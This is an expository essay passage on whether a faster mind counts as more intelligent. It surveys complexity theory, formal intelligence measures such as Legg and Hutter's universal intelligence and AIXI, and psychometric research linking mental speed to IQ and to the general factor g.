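| *n* | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000,000,000 | a million-fold |
| *n*² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | a thousand-fold |
| 2ⁿ | 39 | 59 | 20 |

In the last row, each increase of one in *n* doubles the work. A million is about 2 multiplied by itself 20 times, so a million-fold speed-up pays for only about 20 doublings:

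log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9.

If a mind's method needs 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem of size n, a millionfold speed-up raises the largest size it can handle in a given time by about 20, whatever size it starts from. A mind that could handle problems of size 500 could then handle problems of size 520 or so.

In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A machine can always settle this by checking every string of that length, of which there are 2ⁿ if there are two possible symbols. Aaronson remarks that for *n* = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before any computer finishes. A mind that could check a trillion strings would need 49 successive million-fold speed-ups to check all 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

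A better method can solve problems that no realistic speed-up could. Aaronson's example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with only one pigeon in each. Someone can write this problem as a long logical formula and give it to a standard program that searches for ways to satisfy such formulas. The programs Aaronson describes try one arrangement after another, and the number of steps they need grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A person thinks far more slowly but can immediately see that the task is impossible by comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes, and the same reasoning works for a million pigeons.

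These results support Vinge, but they have limits. Aaronson stresses that the problems complexity theorists call intractable seem to be at least as hard for humans as for computers. If every possible method needs an exponential number of steps, a more intelligent mind will get stuck at nearly the same point as a fast one. Speed is a poor substitute for ability only where a much better method exists, and it is often very hard to prove whether one does. The labels can also mislead, since a method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps counts as inefficient but would be much faster in practice than one that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which counts as efficient.

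We also don't know which row of the table describes ordinary human thought. If the time an average physicist needs to find a new theory grows as *n*², a million-fold speed-up would be a huge advantage. If it grows as 2ⁿ, Finney was right about general relativity for all practical purposes.

Unlimited resources would make intelligence almost unnecessary. Aaronson describes a table that lists every possible conversation up to some length, along with what a particular person would say next at each point. Looking up the next line takes no intelligence, yet the table would give the same replies as that person. It would be far too big to fit in the observable universe. Critics of Searle have argued that a compact program with the same input-output behaviour would differ from the table, because it would need something like concepts and an ability to reason to be so compact. Aaronson finds the idea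 interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. If the critics are right, a good part of intelligence is the ability to produce such behaviour with limited time and memory.

### Building a mind that can

A mind that can't do a task may still be able to build one that can. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's distinction between a system's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, and its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do by first creating other systems. According to this summary, fast, collective and quality superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others.

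Bostrom was already working towards this idea in the poodle thread. He proposed that an ordinary person who knew some basic programming could, with less than a week's teaching, program an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms to be superintelligent. The program could be crude, such as one that simulates the evolution of life from conditions on the early Earth, or one that tries out enormous numbers of artificial neural networks and keeps the best. Bostrom thought that a clever person might discover such a method in a few months, or even in an afternoon, and that nobody had done so because it would be too inefficient to be useful.

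Exhaustive search is another way for time to make up for ability, because the person only has to recognise the answer when it turns up. Proofs suit this approach well, because checking a proof is routine even when finding it is not. With unlimited time and paper, someone of modest talent could find a proof of any provable statement by writing out every string of symbols in order of length and checking each. With limited time, the difference between recognising an answer and finding one matters a great deal. The P versus NP problem is the question of whether solutions that can be checked efficiently can always be found efficiently, and nearly all experts believe the answer is no. Aaronson says that if the answer were yes, it would be as though anyone able to appreciate a symphony could compose one.

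Intelligence is harder to check than a proof. In a message of 7 October 1997, Bostrom concedes that the ordinary person would need to write a program to test whether a network is intelligent, since judging the candidates one by one would take too long. A fixed IQ test wouldn't work, because the search would find a network that can answer those questions and do nothing else.

Finney raised another difficulty in a message of 8 October 1997. He recalled a proposal, which he attributed to the engineer Eric Drexler, to rerun the whole evolution of life on tiny, fast computers until human-level minds appeared, and then let it run for a few more minutes. Finney joked that the simulated people would stop getting smarter at that point and build their own simulations, whose inhabitants would do the same.

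Equal indirect reach is therefore a plausible claim about minds that can already design other minds and recognise a better one. Ordinary humans may be among them, since some build computers and test what the computers do. Vinge's dog almost certainly isn't, because it can't write the search program or judge the results. It would also have no reason to start searching, even if it spent a thousand years alone with a tape and coloured lights.

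## Do formal definitions count speed and computing cost?

The examples of slow doctors and sped-up poodles rely on the everyday sense of "intelligent", which is vague enough to support both sides. Several computer scientists have tried to replace it with a formula. A formula either includes a term for time and computing or it doesn't, so it settles whether a sped-up mind counts as more intelligent under that definition. Whether to accept that answer depends on the reasons for accepting the formula.

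### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best known of these formulas in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed what experts' definitions of human intelligence have in common into one phrase, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it mathematically.

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and this repeats without end. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess "one" every time. If they are biased, another guess may win more, and an intelligent player will notice this after some rounds. Legg and Hutter think that seemingly any game, problem or test fits this pattern.

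The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, in the form of a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward.
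- E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, provided that the total reward it pays out never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself.
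- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total, and each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as part of being intelligent. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in a test should answer 10, even though a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

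Scores depend heavily on the weights. An environment of 3 bits counts 128 times as much as one of 10 bits. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns no rewards outside one fairly complex game, and a crude program that records which actions have brought rewards would beat it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, estimate that the 16 or so simplest environments carry about 95 per cent of the total weight, so a genius who was careless in simple environments would score badly. An environment's measured complexity also depends somewhat on the programming language used to describe it, and Legg and Hutter admit that changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents.

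### An environment that waits

The first section compared systems by the share of tasks they complete in a range *T*, within time *t* and using resources *r*. Legg and Hutter set *T* to all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, and put no limit on *t* or *r*. The interaction history records the order of events but not when they happen. After each observation, the environment does nothing until the agent acts, whether that takes a microsecond or a century.

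A pure speed-up therefore leaves the total unchanged. If a mind runs a million times faster but still gives the same answers to the same histories, its rule π is the same, and so is V(π, μ) in every environment. On this measure, Chalmers was right to treat speed and intelligence as independent.

Learning in fewer turns does count, however. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead by 936 to 900. In the final definition the total reward can't exceed 1, so later rewards have to shrink, and an agent that needs many turns to learn may miss most of the available reward. An agent that learns in few turns is "data efficient" in their terms, however long it takes over each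 turn.

Extra computing can also raise the score if it changes the answers. A chess program with a time limit may find better moves on a faster computer, which would change π.

The formula can be made sensitive to speed by building a clock into the environment. Suppose the environment sends a new observation at every tick and treats silence as an action called "no action". If a slow mind chooses "no action" for a million ticks while a fast one answers at the first, the definition no longer treats them as the same agent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the original definition already allows this. They don't much like the solution, because somebody has to choose the length of a tick from outside the formula, and a choice of a few seconds would reflect human timescales.

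### The agent with the highest score

The agent with the greatest possible universal intelligence is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier. At every turn it does roughly the following:

1. It considers every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones.
2. It adjusts those weights according to how well each environment accounts for the history so far.
3. It works through all the ways the interaction might continue, and how likely each one is.
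4. It takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

No computer can run AIXI, because no program can work out K(μ) for every environment. Even if the values of K were supplied, the third step would take far too much computing. With only four possible actions and ten possible perceptions, each turn can go 40 ways. Looking 20 turns ahead means considering 40²⁰ sequences, or about 10³², and AIXI has to look much further ahead in infinitely many environments. In theory it can do this only because each environment stays unchanged until AIXI acts, and the amount of computing it uses isn't counted.

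The same problem makes the measure hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe it as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can approach the true value in the limit, and say this makes a practical test difficult to build. Legg and Hutter had suggested replacing K with a complexity measure that also counts running time. That would help, but it would count only the running time of the program describing the environment, not the agent's own computation.

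### "Superfluous, or wrong"

Some people want the definition of intelligence to include limits on resources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, defines intelligence as the best use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter reply that adding resource limits is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing is an unavoidable part of reality, they argue, a definition needn't mention it. If it isn't, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to say that the amazing machines built with it were not intelligent.

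They add that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't consider it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They make a similar objection to W. D. Smith's definition, which uses only problems that an efficient method can solve. They argue that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems too, those agents would surely be more intelligent.

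The first half of the dilemma, that adding resource limits is superfluous, doesn't work very well. Every real agent has limited resources, but those limits differ. If one system needs a phone to produce a set of answers and another needs a data centre to produce the same set, universal intelligence rates them equally, while a measure that counts resources does not. Adding the limits would therefore change the ranking.

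The rat example is a better argument, but it only counts against dividing ability by brain size, not against setting deadlines. A rat that took ten years to solve each problem would be like the slow doctor, and people disagree about him.

Legg and Hutter call it a key goal of AI to find methods that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computing. They treat this efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence itself. That seems sensible, but it doesn't settle which quantity people mean when they call one mind more intelligent than another.

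### Tests with a clock

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe ask how a very slow agent can be as intelligent as a very quick one that gets the same result. They accept that dull agents probably couldn't solve many difficult problems even in infinite time, but call it "quite an assumption" to treat time and intelligence as independent. Ignoring time would also make intelligent systems look easier to build than they are, since a program that tries everything would be good enough.

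Their version of the measure uses a finite sample of environments. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and each environment is balanced so that random actions earn zero on average. The agent has a fixed amount of real time, τ, in each environment. Scoring an agent fairly under this arrangement is surprisingly hard.

A time limit on each action would have to suit agents of very different speeds. If the score is the total reward, a fast agent that does slightly better than chance can also score highly by acting as often as possible. Making all agents act at fixed intervals would prevent this, but fast agents would waste most of the test waiting. Averaging the reward per action also prevents it, but then an agent can act at random until its average happens to be positive, then stop acting to preserve it.

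They prevent this by ignoring some of the latest rewards if the agent stops early. If it completes *n* actions, the last of them at time *t*, only the first

*n* × *t*/τ

rewards count, rounded down to a whole number. An agent that takes 20 actions in the first six minutes of an hour and then stops has 20 × 6/60 = 2 rewards left in its average. The lucky ones at the end no longer help it.

The test counts speed, but averaging the rewards limits how much. If two agents already know which button earns the maximum reward, and one presses it ten times in an hour while the other presses it 10,000 times, both average a reward of 1 per press. The faster agent scores higher only if it uses the extra presses to learn something. The test also adjusts for the difficulty of each environment and the time allowed, and testers can set this adjustment to give speed more or less weight.

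The phrase "an anytime intelligence test" in the paper's title refers to a test that an examiner can stop at any moment and still get an estimate, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs. The term comes from anytime algorithms, programs that can be interrupted whenever an answer is needed and tend to give better answers with more time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suspect that agents that work this way, finding something reasonable quickly and then improving it, are more adaptable than agents that produce nothing good for a long time.

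### Dividing by computing, or by experience

A more direct way to count resources is to divide by them. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, first defines "pragmatic general intelligence", which resembles Legg and Hutter's measure but lets the user choose how much each goal and environment matters. "Efficient pragmatic general intelligence" then divides success by the computing used to achieve it. For a single goal, the ratio is

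degree of success ÷ computing used,

and the overall score is an average over goals and environments. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which restates the definition, specifies that the agent works over a timescale natural to each goal.

Whether a speed-up raises this score depends on how computing is measured. If it is measured in operations, a faster processor still performs the same number, so the score doesn't change unless the original was too slow to finish in the natural time for the goal. If it is measured in seconds of running time, a thousand-fold speed-up multiplies the score by a thousand.

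Dividing success by the computing used can also rank an almost useless agent above a capable one. An agent that achieves 1 per cent of a goal with one unit of computing scores 0.01, while one that achieves all of it with 1,000 units scores 0.001, so the first is ten times as intelligent by this measure. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* mentions an alternative that avoids this problem by treating time, memory and energy as separate objectives and balancing them against success. But two agents may then each be better in some respect, with no overall winner.

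In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) summarizes the constraints in his definition as priors, which are what the system knows at the start, and experience, rather than time or computing power. Under this definition, a system that needs 10 examples to learn a game is more intelligent, other things equal, than one that needs 10,000. *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a survey, says that Chollet's definition descends from Legg and Hutter's, although the two reward different things.

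Neither constraint includes processor time, memory or energy. If two systems start with the same knowledge and master a game after the same ten examples, they are equally efficient learners in this sense, even if one takes an hour and the other a month. A system can also substitute computing for experience by testing an enormous number of possible rules against its ten examples. If its thinking time is limited, a faster computer would let it test more rules and perhaps need fewer examples. The version of learning efficiency that Chen considers avoids this by adding the condition that the learners have equal computing power.

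### Working with too little

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition doesn't divide performance by time or computing cost. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, he explains that a real system has finite hardware, can't control what happens around it, and can't predict when a new task will arrive or how urgent it will be.

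Wang says that most AI systems don't work like this. If an algorithm takes three seconds to solve a problem, its user has no answer after two seconds and gains nothing by waiting longer than three. The system has limited resources, but they are enough for the tasks it accepts, and it doesn't attempt the others. Anytime algorithms meet part of his requirement because the environment determines when they stop, but he thinks very few systems have met all of it.

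He replies to Legg and Hutter that a limit on resources is one of the defining features of intelligence. A theory can leave out details, he says, but not the features that define its subject. He adds that giving a limited system more resources doesn't necessarily make it more like one with unlimited resources, so AIXI may be a poor standard for judging real systems.

This is a good criticism of AIXI as an ideal, but it is less useful for comparing two minds because it sets a condition for being intelligent without providing a score. Wang also believes that once a computer has enough knowledge and resources to solve a problem routinely, solving it takes only computation, not intelligence. Many people would find it hard to accept what follows from this, that adding computing power could mean a task no longer requires intelligence, even though the program is the same and solves more problems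 than before.

### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now often called Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table like Aaronson's. It would pass the Turing test, in which human judges try to tell a computer from a person through typed conversation. Block concluded that behaviour alone isn't enough for intelligence.

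Legg and Hutter accept that Block's example applies to their measure but deny that it matters. They "do not care" whether a machine that succeeds in a huge range of environments uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. This position is consistent, and reasonable for someone who wants to use the machine. But it assumes that how a system reaches its answers has no bearing on whether it is intelligent, and Block's example was meant to challenge that assumption.

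A time limit doesn't exclude the table either. Looking up an answer takes very few steps, so if such a table could exist and be read quickly, it would do extremely well on any timed test. But it would have to be enormous. Legg and Hutter report Dowe's earlier suggestion that a machine should also have to hold its knowledge in compressed form, which would rule out a table of ready-made answers.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, makes compactness the definition itself. The "intelligence density" of a system is

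log *N* ÷ *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce and *C* is the length of its full description, including program and data, in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is no help in describing the other.

A table that stores a reply to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each. Its density is therefore about 1,300 ÷ 10⁴⁰³, or roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. For multiplication, a table of the 100 products of single digits takes up 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01, and a bigger table has an even lower density. A short program for long multiplication stays the same length however large the numbers become, so its density grows without limit. In Choi's terms, the program counts as knowing multiplication, while the table counts only as memorising it.

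The definition handles Block's example well but has more trouble with the opposite case, a very short and very slow program. A few pages of code could play perfect chess on a board of any size by following every line of play to the end. The code stays the same length as the number of possible positions grows, so by this criterion the program should count as knowing chess. Yet even on an ordinary board, it would not choose its first move within the lifetime of the universe. The formula has no term for running time, so neither this slowness nor a speed-up would change the program's score.

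Choi also leaves out the working memory that a program uses as it runs, and some of the results depend on this. An electronic circuit that adds numbers of *n* digits needs more parts as *n* grows, so Choi says that it computes sums without knowing addition. A program for addition keeps the same length, so it knows. But a real computer needs more memory to add longer numbers, just as the circuit needs more parts. If the memory counted, the difference between them would shrink or disappear. (Choi takes the number of the circuit's outputs to be 2²ⁿ, which is the number of pairs of inputs. Many pairs have the same sum, and there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ different sums, though this doesn't affect the conclusion.)

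The density values are of little use for ranking systems. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, while a language model of a trillion bits that handled all those 100-word conversations would have a density of about one billionth. Choi says the important measure is how density changes as the tasks get larger, which avoids calling the gate more intelligent. But the definition then mainly sorts systems into types, and doesn't determine which of two systems that both know a subject is more intelligent.

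So a definition has to limit both size and time to exclude the table and the endless search, because a size limit excludes only the table and a time limit excludes only the search.

### Energy and other costs

Other proposals from 2026 count physical resources. Djordjevic measures how much useful information a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. Information is useful if it helps the system predict or control things that matter to its survival or its goals.

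In Djordjevic's small worked example, two systems learn which of two actions is safe. One learns the rule, and the other memorises all four combinations of the relevant signal and an irrelevant one. Both choose perfectly in training, but the rule learner is 50 per cent more efficient. In a later test, it also copes with all the varied environments, while the memoriser copes with 54 per cent. The efficiency result follows from an assumption that the memoriser needs three energy-consuming steps per trial and the rule learner only two, so it is less impressive than it sounds. More usefully, the proposal keeps efficiency separate from capability. A trained system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of zero, but Djordjevic doesn't conclude that it has no intelligence.

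Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, measures intelligence by dividing the physical work a system does towards a goal by the information it irreversibly processes. A system therefore scores well if it causes large effects with little processing. One of the paper's examples is a single flipped bit that sets off a large automated action. That does not seem to be a sign of intelligence. A simple switch that opens a dam at the right water level does a lot of useful work with one bit, and would presumably outscore an engineer who spends a year designing a better dam.

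Jiang (2026), in *CPR-IE*, gives a formula that combines how compactly a system represents things, how well it predicts, and what resources it uses. The penalty for resources is logarithmic. When all three quantities are weighted equally, a system that uses a million times the reference amount of a resource still scores about a ninth of what it would score at the reference amount. Changing the weights can change which system ranks higher. In one example, two systems tie at 2.36, but doubling the weight on compactness puts one ahead by 9.45 to 2.36, and doubling the weight on prediction reverses this. Jiang says the formula measures efficiency and isn't a definition of intelligence. He also recommends treating a strict deadline as a condition that a system must meet before it gets a score, so that accuracy can't make up for lateness, which is good advice for the other definitions too.

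### Two systems, opposite rankings

Two invented systems illustrate these differences. System A solves 90 per cent of a set of problems if it has an hour for each, but only 10 per cent if it has a minute. System B solves 60 per cent within a minute and no more with extra time. Both have an unlimited supply of similar problems.

| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved with no time limit | 90% | 60% | A |
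| Share solved within one minute | 10% | 60% | B |
| Problems solved per hour, if A spends an hour on each | 0.9 | 36 | B |
| Problems solved per hour, if A gives up after a minute | 6 | 36 | B |

The last two rows differ because the number of problems A solves per hour depends on how long it works on each one before giving up. If A abandons anything it can't solve in a minute, it solves more per hour but never solves the harder problems that only it can solve. B is the better purchase for someone with thousands of routine problems, while A is worth trying on an important problem that B has already failed to solve.

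Legg and Hutter's measure puts no limit on time, so A would score higher if every problem had the same weight. But the measure gives simpler problems more weight, so B might score higher if the few problems that A never solves include the very simplest and B solves those.

Under Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's approach, B scores higher if the test allows a minute per problem, and A scores higher if it allows an hour. A also resembles the adaptable systems they describe because it keeps improving with time, although its starting point of 10 per cent is low.

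Goertzel's ratio depends on the hardware A and B use. If both run on the same computer and use it fully, A's 0.9 takes 60 minutes of computing and B's 0.6 takes one, so B's ratio is 40 times A's. But if A's computer is 60 times less powerful, an hour of A uses the same computing as a minute of B, and A's ratio is 1.5 times B's. The figures in the table would be the same in both cases, so they don't settle which ratio is higher. They don't settle the comparison on Chollet's definition either, which requires knowing how much each system knew at first and how many examples it learned from, or on Choi's, which requires knowing the length of each system's program.

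Now suppose that A moves to a computer 60 times as fast and nothing else changes. It now spends a minute on each problem and still solves 90 per cent of them, which is 54 an hour, so it beats B on every line of the table. Its universal intelligence stays the same. Speeding up B by the same factor would let it solve 36 problems a minute, but it would still fail on the same 40 per cent.

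## How do human intelligence tests treat speed?

Psychologists face the choice between system A and system B when they decide how long a test should last. A short test favours people who work quickly over those who can solve the hardest problems, and a long test does the reverse. Psychologists have built tests of both kinds and studied how far the same people do well on both.

### Speed tests and power tests

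A speed test has so many easy items that most people run out of time. Nearly everyone could answer any one of them, so the score is the number completed. A power test allows enough time for every item, and the score depends only on whether the answers are right. Its items are usually harder, since otherwise everyone would get full marks. *Are Speeded Tests Unfair?*, a study of time limits in mathematics, points out that most real tests mix the two.

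Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker chooses the piece that completes a pattern, began as a power test, with no time limit. Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?*, quotes an argument for keeping it untimed. The argument is that it would make no sense to give high jumpers a time limit and make them start at the lowest bar, because the best might run out of time before reaching the heights that only they can clear. Testers often set a limit anyway, for practical reasons. A few people in Gonthier's laboratory kept working on the harder version for over an hour.

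Gonthier gave that version under three degrees of time pressure. Even when the limit left everyone enough time to finish at a leisurely pace, people sped up from the first item, and by more than they needed to. Time pressure lowered accuracy by 0.35 of a standard deviation, which would be about five points on an IQ scale. People also used poorer strategies. A good but slow strategy is to work out what the missing piece must look like before choosing an answer, while a less demanding one is to try each answer and see whether it seems to fit. A deadline can therefore change how a person thinks as well as cut the thinking short, so timed and untimed scores may come from different methods.

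### Ability without a deadline

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a definition that removes the clock altogether. Thurstone (1937), in *Ability, motivation, and speed*, defines a person's ability as the difficulty at which they have an even chance of completing a task in infinite time. If P(*E*, *t*) is the chance of completing a task of difficulty *E* within time *t*, ability is the value of *E* for which

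P(*E*, ∞) = 1/2.

Suppose someone with unlimited time solves 80 per cent of puzzles at level 5, 50 per cent at level 6 and 20 per cent at level 7. Their ability is 6, whether a typical puzzle takes them a minute or a month. Similarly, Thurstone treats motivation as affecting how fast a person works, but not the level of difficulty they can reach.

On this definition a pure speed-up adds nothing, so the slow doctor and the fast doctor have the same ability.

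No test can last forever, but this may not matter much in practice. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* argues that people's performance on power tests should level off as they slow down, so a tester only needs to allow enough time to reach the plateau. That assumption is reasonable for a person solving puzzles, but less safe for a system that keeps improving for as long as it runs, because the tester has no natural place to stop. Unlimited time would also give full credit for exhaustive search, which is a questionable basis for a high ability score.

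### Speed and the general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, *g*, which is a statistical estimate of what a person's scores on many tests have in common. The pattern alone doesn't show what causes it.

Most major IQ tests now draw on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy. Below it are broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and short-term memory, and below those are more than 80 narrow ones. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities, three of which concern speed: processing speed on simple mental tasks, reaction or decision speed, and speed of movement. Gonthier adds a fourth, fluency in retrieving things from long-term memory, and says it is unclear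 whether these belong to a single speed factor. The speed at which someone solves a complex reasoning problem doesn't correspond neatly to any of them.

In this model speed is only one part of intelligence, and a person can be strong in it but weak in reasoning. The psychologist Arthur Jensen gave speed a much larger role. According to *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, a study of different ways of measuring mental speed, he proposed that the speed of elementary processes, such as taking in a signal or retrieving a memory, contributes to *g* itself. If he was right, some people reason better partly because their brains are faster.

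### Quick on easy problems, slow on hard ones

Much evidence shows that quicker people tend to score higher. Sheppard and Vernon (2008), in *Intelligence and speed of information-processing*, reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between general intelligence and reaction time was about −0.22 when there was a single signal and about −0.40 when people had to react to one of eight. The correlations are negative because a longer time means a slower person. Squaring them shows that they account for only about 5 and 16 per cent of the variation in scores, though some writers call them strong.

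Part of the correlation could come from the intelligence test's time limit, since quick people get through more of the test. *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023) checked this with 200 people aged 17 to 30. They took a reasoning test in four parts of three or four minutes each. They also pressed a key as soon as a plus sign appeared in a box on a screen, with one, two or four boxes to watch. Reaction time correlated with reasoning at −0.42. With the effect of the time limit statistically separated out, the correlation was −0.32, so the time limit explained some of the correlation but not most of it.

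They then split the reaction times into two parts. The part that did not change with the number of boxes had almost no correlation with reasoning (−0.07), while the part that grew with the number of boxes correlated at −0.48. This suggests that reasoning is related to how fast people handle a choice rather than how fast they see a signal and move a finger. But earlier studies of the same task found that the increase per choice was a worse predictor than plain reaction time, so the result may depend on the statistical model.

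On hard problems, people with higher *g* tend to take longer. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) analysed data on 1,176 young adults who had taken two simple speed tests and an untimed set of 24 matrix puzzles. People with higher *g* did better on both speed tests, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25. But they took longer to reach correct answers on the puzzles, with a correlation of 0.50 between *g* and median time.

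One possible explanation for this is that the puzzles get steadily harder and the test ends after five wrong answers in a row, so abler people spend more of their time on hard puzzles. To rule this out, Schirner and colleagues compared times on each puzzle separately. Higher scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out as an explanation. The times are for correct answers only, and a low scorer's correct answer to a very hard puzzle is more likely than a high scorer's to be a quick, lucky guess.

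Both findings can be true because the time a person takes depends on how many steps they complete as well as how fast each step is. Suppose Ana needs one second for each step of reasoning and Ben needs two. On an easy puzzle with three steps, Ana finishes in three seconds and Ben in six. On a hard puzzle with 60 steps, Ana completes them all and answers correctly after a minute, while Ben loses track after 20 steps and guesses after 40 seconds. Ana takes longer on the hard puzzle even though she thinks faster. *Faster ≠ Smarter*, a study of children, is consistent with this explanation. More able children took longer over the answers they got wrong, especially when the task matched their ability, which looks more like persistence than slow thinking.

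Schirner and colleagues offer a different account, in which deciding too quickly causes mistakes on hard puzzles. Solving one means holding partial results in memory while working on the rest, and a brain that settles each point too soon will get some of them wrong. In their computer simulations of individual brains, networks with more synchronised activity decided more slowly and made fewer mistakes. The evidence from real brains is weaker. Average connectivity between brain regions correlated at only 0.13 with a person's median time on the puzzles, and at 0.02 with *g*.

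### Nobody has sped up a single brain

These correlations compare people who differ in health, motivation, education and many other ways besides speed. Schirner and colleagues note that reaction time predicts death better than high blood pressure or obesity does, which suggests that reaction time reflects the general condition of the body. A brain in good condition might be both quick and good at reasoning without either causing the other. They also note that training people to be faster doesn't improve their performance on tests they haven't trained for.

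The correlations are good evidence that a tester can learn something about a person's reasoning by timing their reactions, but they can't show what would happen to that person if their brain ran twice as fast.

The closest study to that experiment is *Faster, but not smarter* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2018), a double-blind comparison of nicotine, given through the skin, with a placebo. Nicotine made people faster at a memory task and made a brain response to a stimulus occur earlier, but it had no significant effect on their intelligence test scores. The researchers concluded that features of the brain's structure probably affect both speed and intelligence.

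This evidence against Jensen's theory is useful but not strong. *Faster equals smarter?*, a conference summary of the experiment, reports 47 participants. The result for test scores just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.078), and the estimated effect size was 0.05, not much smaller than the 0.08 for reaction times. A study of this size can't exclude a modest effect. *Smoking and Raven IQ* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1994) had earlier reported that people scored higher on Raven's matrices in a session with smoking than in one without. But people know whether they have just smoked, so their expectations could have affected the scores. Nicotine also speeds up the brain only slightly, and it affects the brain in other ways.

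Even if speed causes intelligence in humans, it might not do so in the sped-up mind of the earlier sections. Gonthier describes a theory that faster people reason better because they can finish using information before it fades from memory. On that theory, the advantage comes from thinking quickly relative to the rate of forgetting. If a computer runs a whole mind a thousand times faster, forgetting speeds up too, and information fades at the same step of reasoning as before. This ratio is like Hutter's ratio of thoughts to events, except that both rates are within the mind.

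### A tenth of the score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human abilities into ten domains for assessing AI, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. Speed is one domain, alongside others such as reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

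The speed domain has ten parts worth 1 per cent each, including reading, writing, simple arithmetic, comparing two items and moving a mouse pointer. A system earns each point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult, and time it spends "thinking" about a simple question counts against it. GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) both scored 3 out of 10, for reading, writing and arithmetic. GPT-5 lost the other points partly because it was slow with images and sound.

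Being faster than the adult earns nothing extra, so a million-fold speed-up can gain the missing points but no more. This is close to Dennett's view that a mind needs to be fast enough for its surroundings. A very slow system loses more than a tenth of the score, because other domains include the rapid production of ideas and words (6 per cent), searching a complicated picture (1 per cent) and conversation without long delays (1 per cent). In total, up to 18 per cent of the score depends at least partly on time. Since AGI means 100 per cent, a system that answered every question perfectly but took a week over each would not qualify.

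Counting speed makes sense if the aim is to match a human being. An educated adult can say at once which of two numbers is larger, and a system that needs a minute lacks something the adult has. Counting speed also means that a developer can't use long running times to raise accuracy without losing points for the delay. The choice of domains also has a basis outside AI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, treats it as a strength of the definition that its proponents can't revise the structure of the human model to suit themselves.

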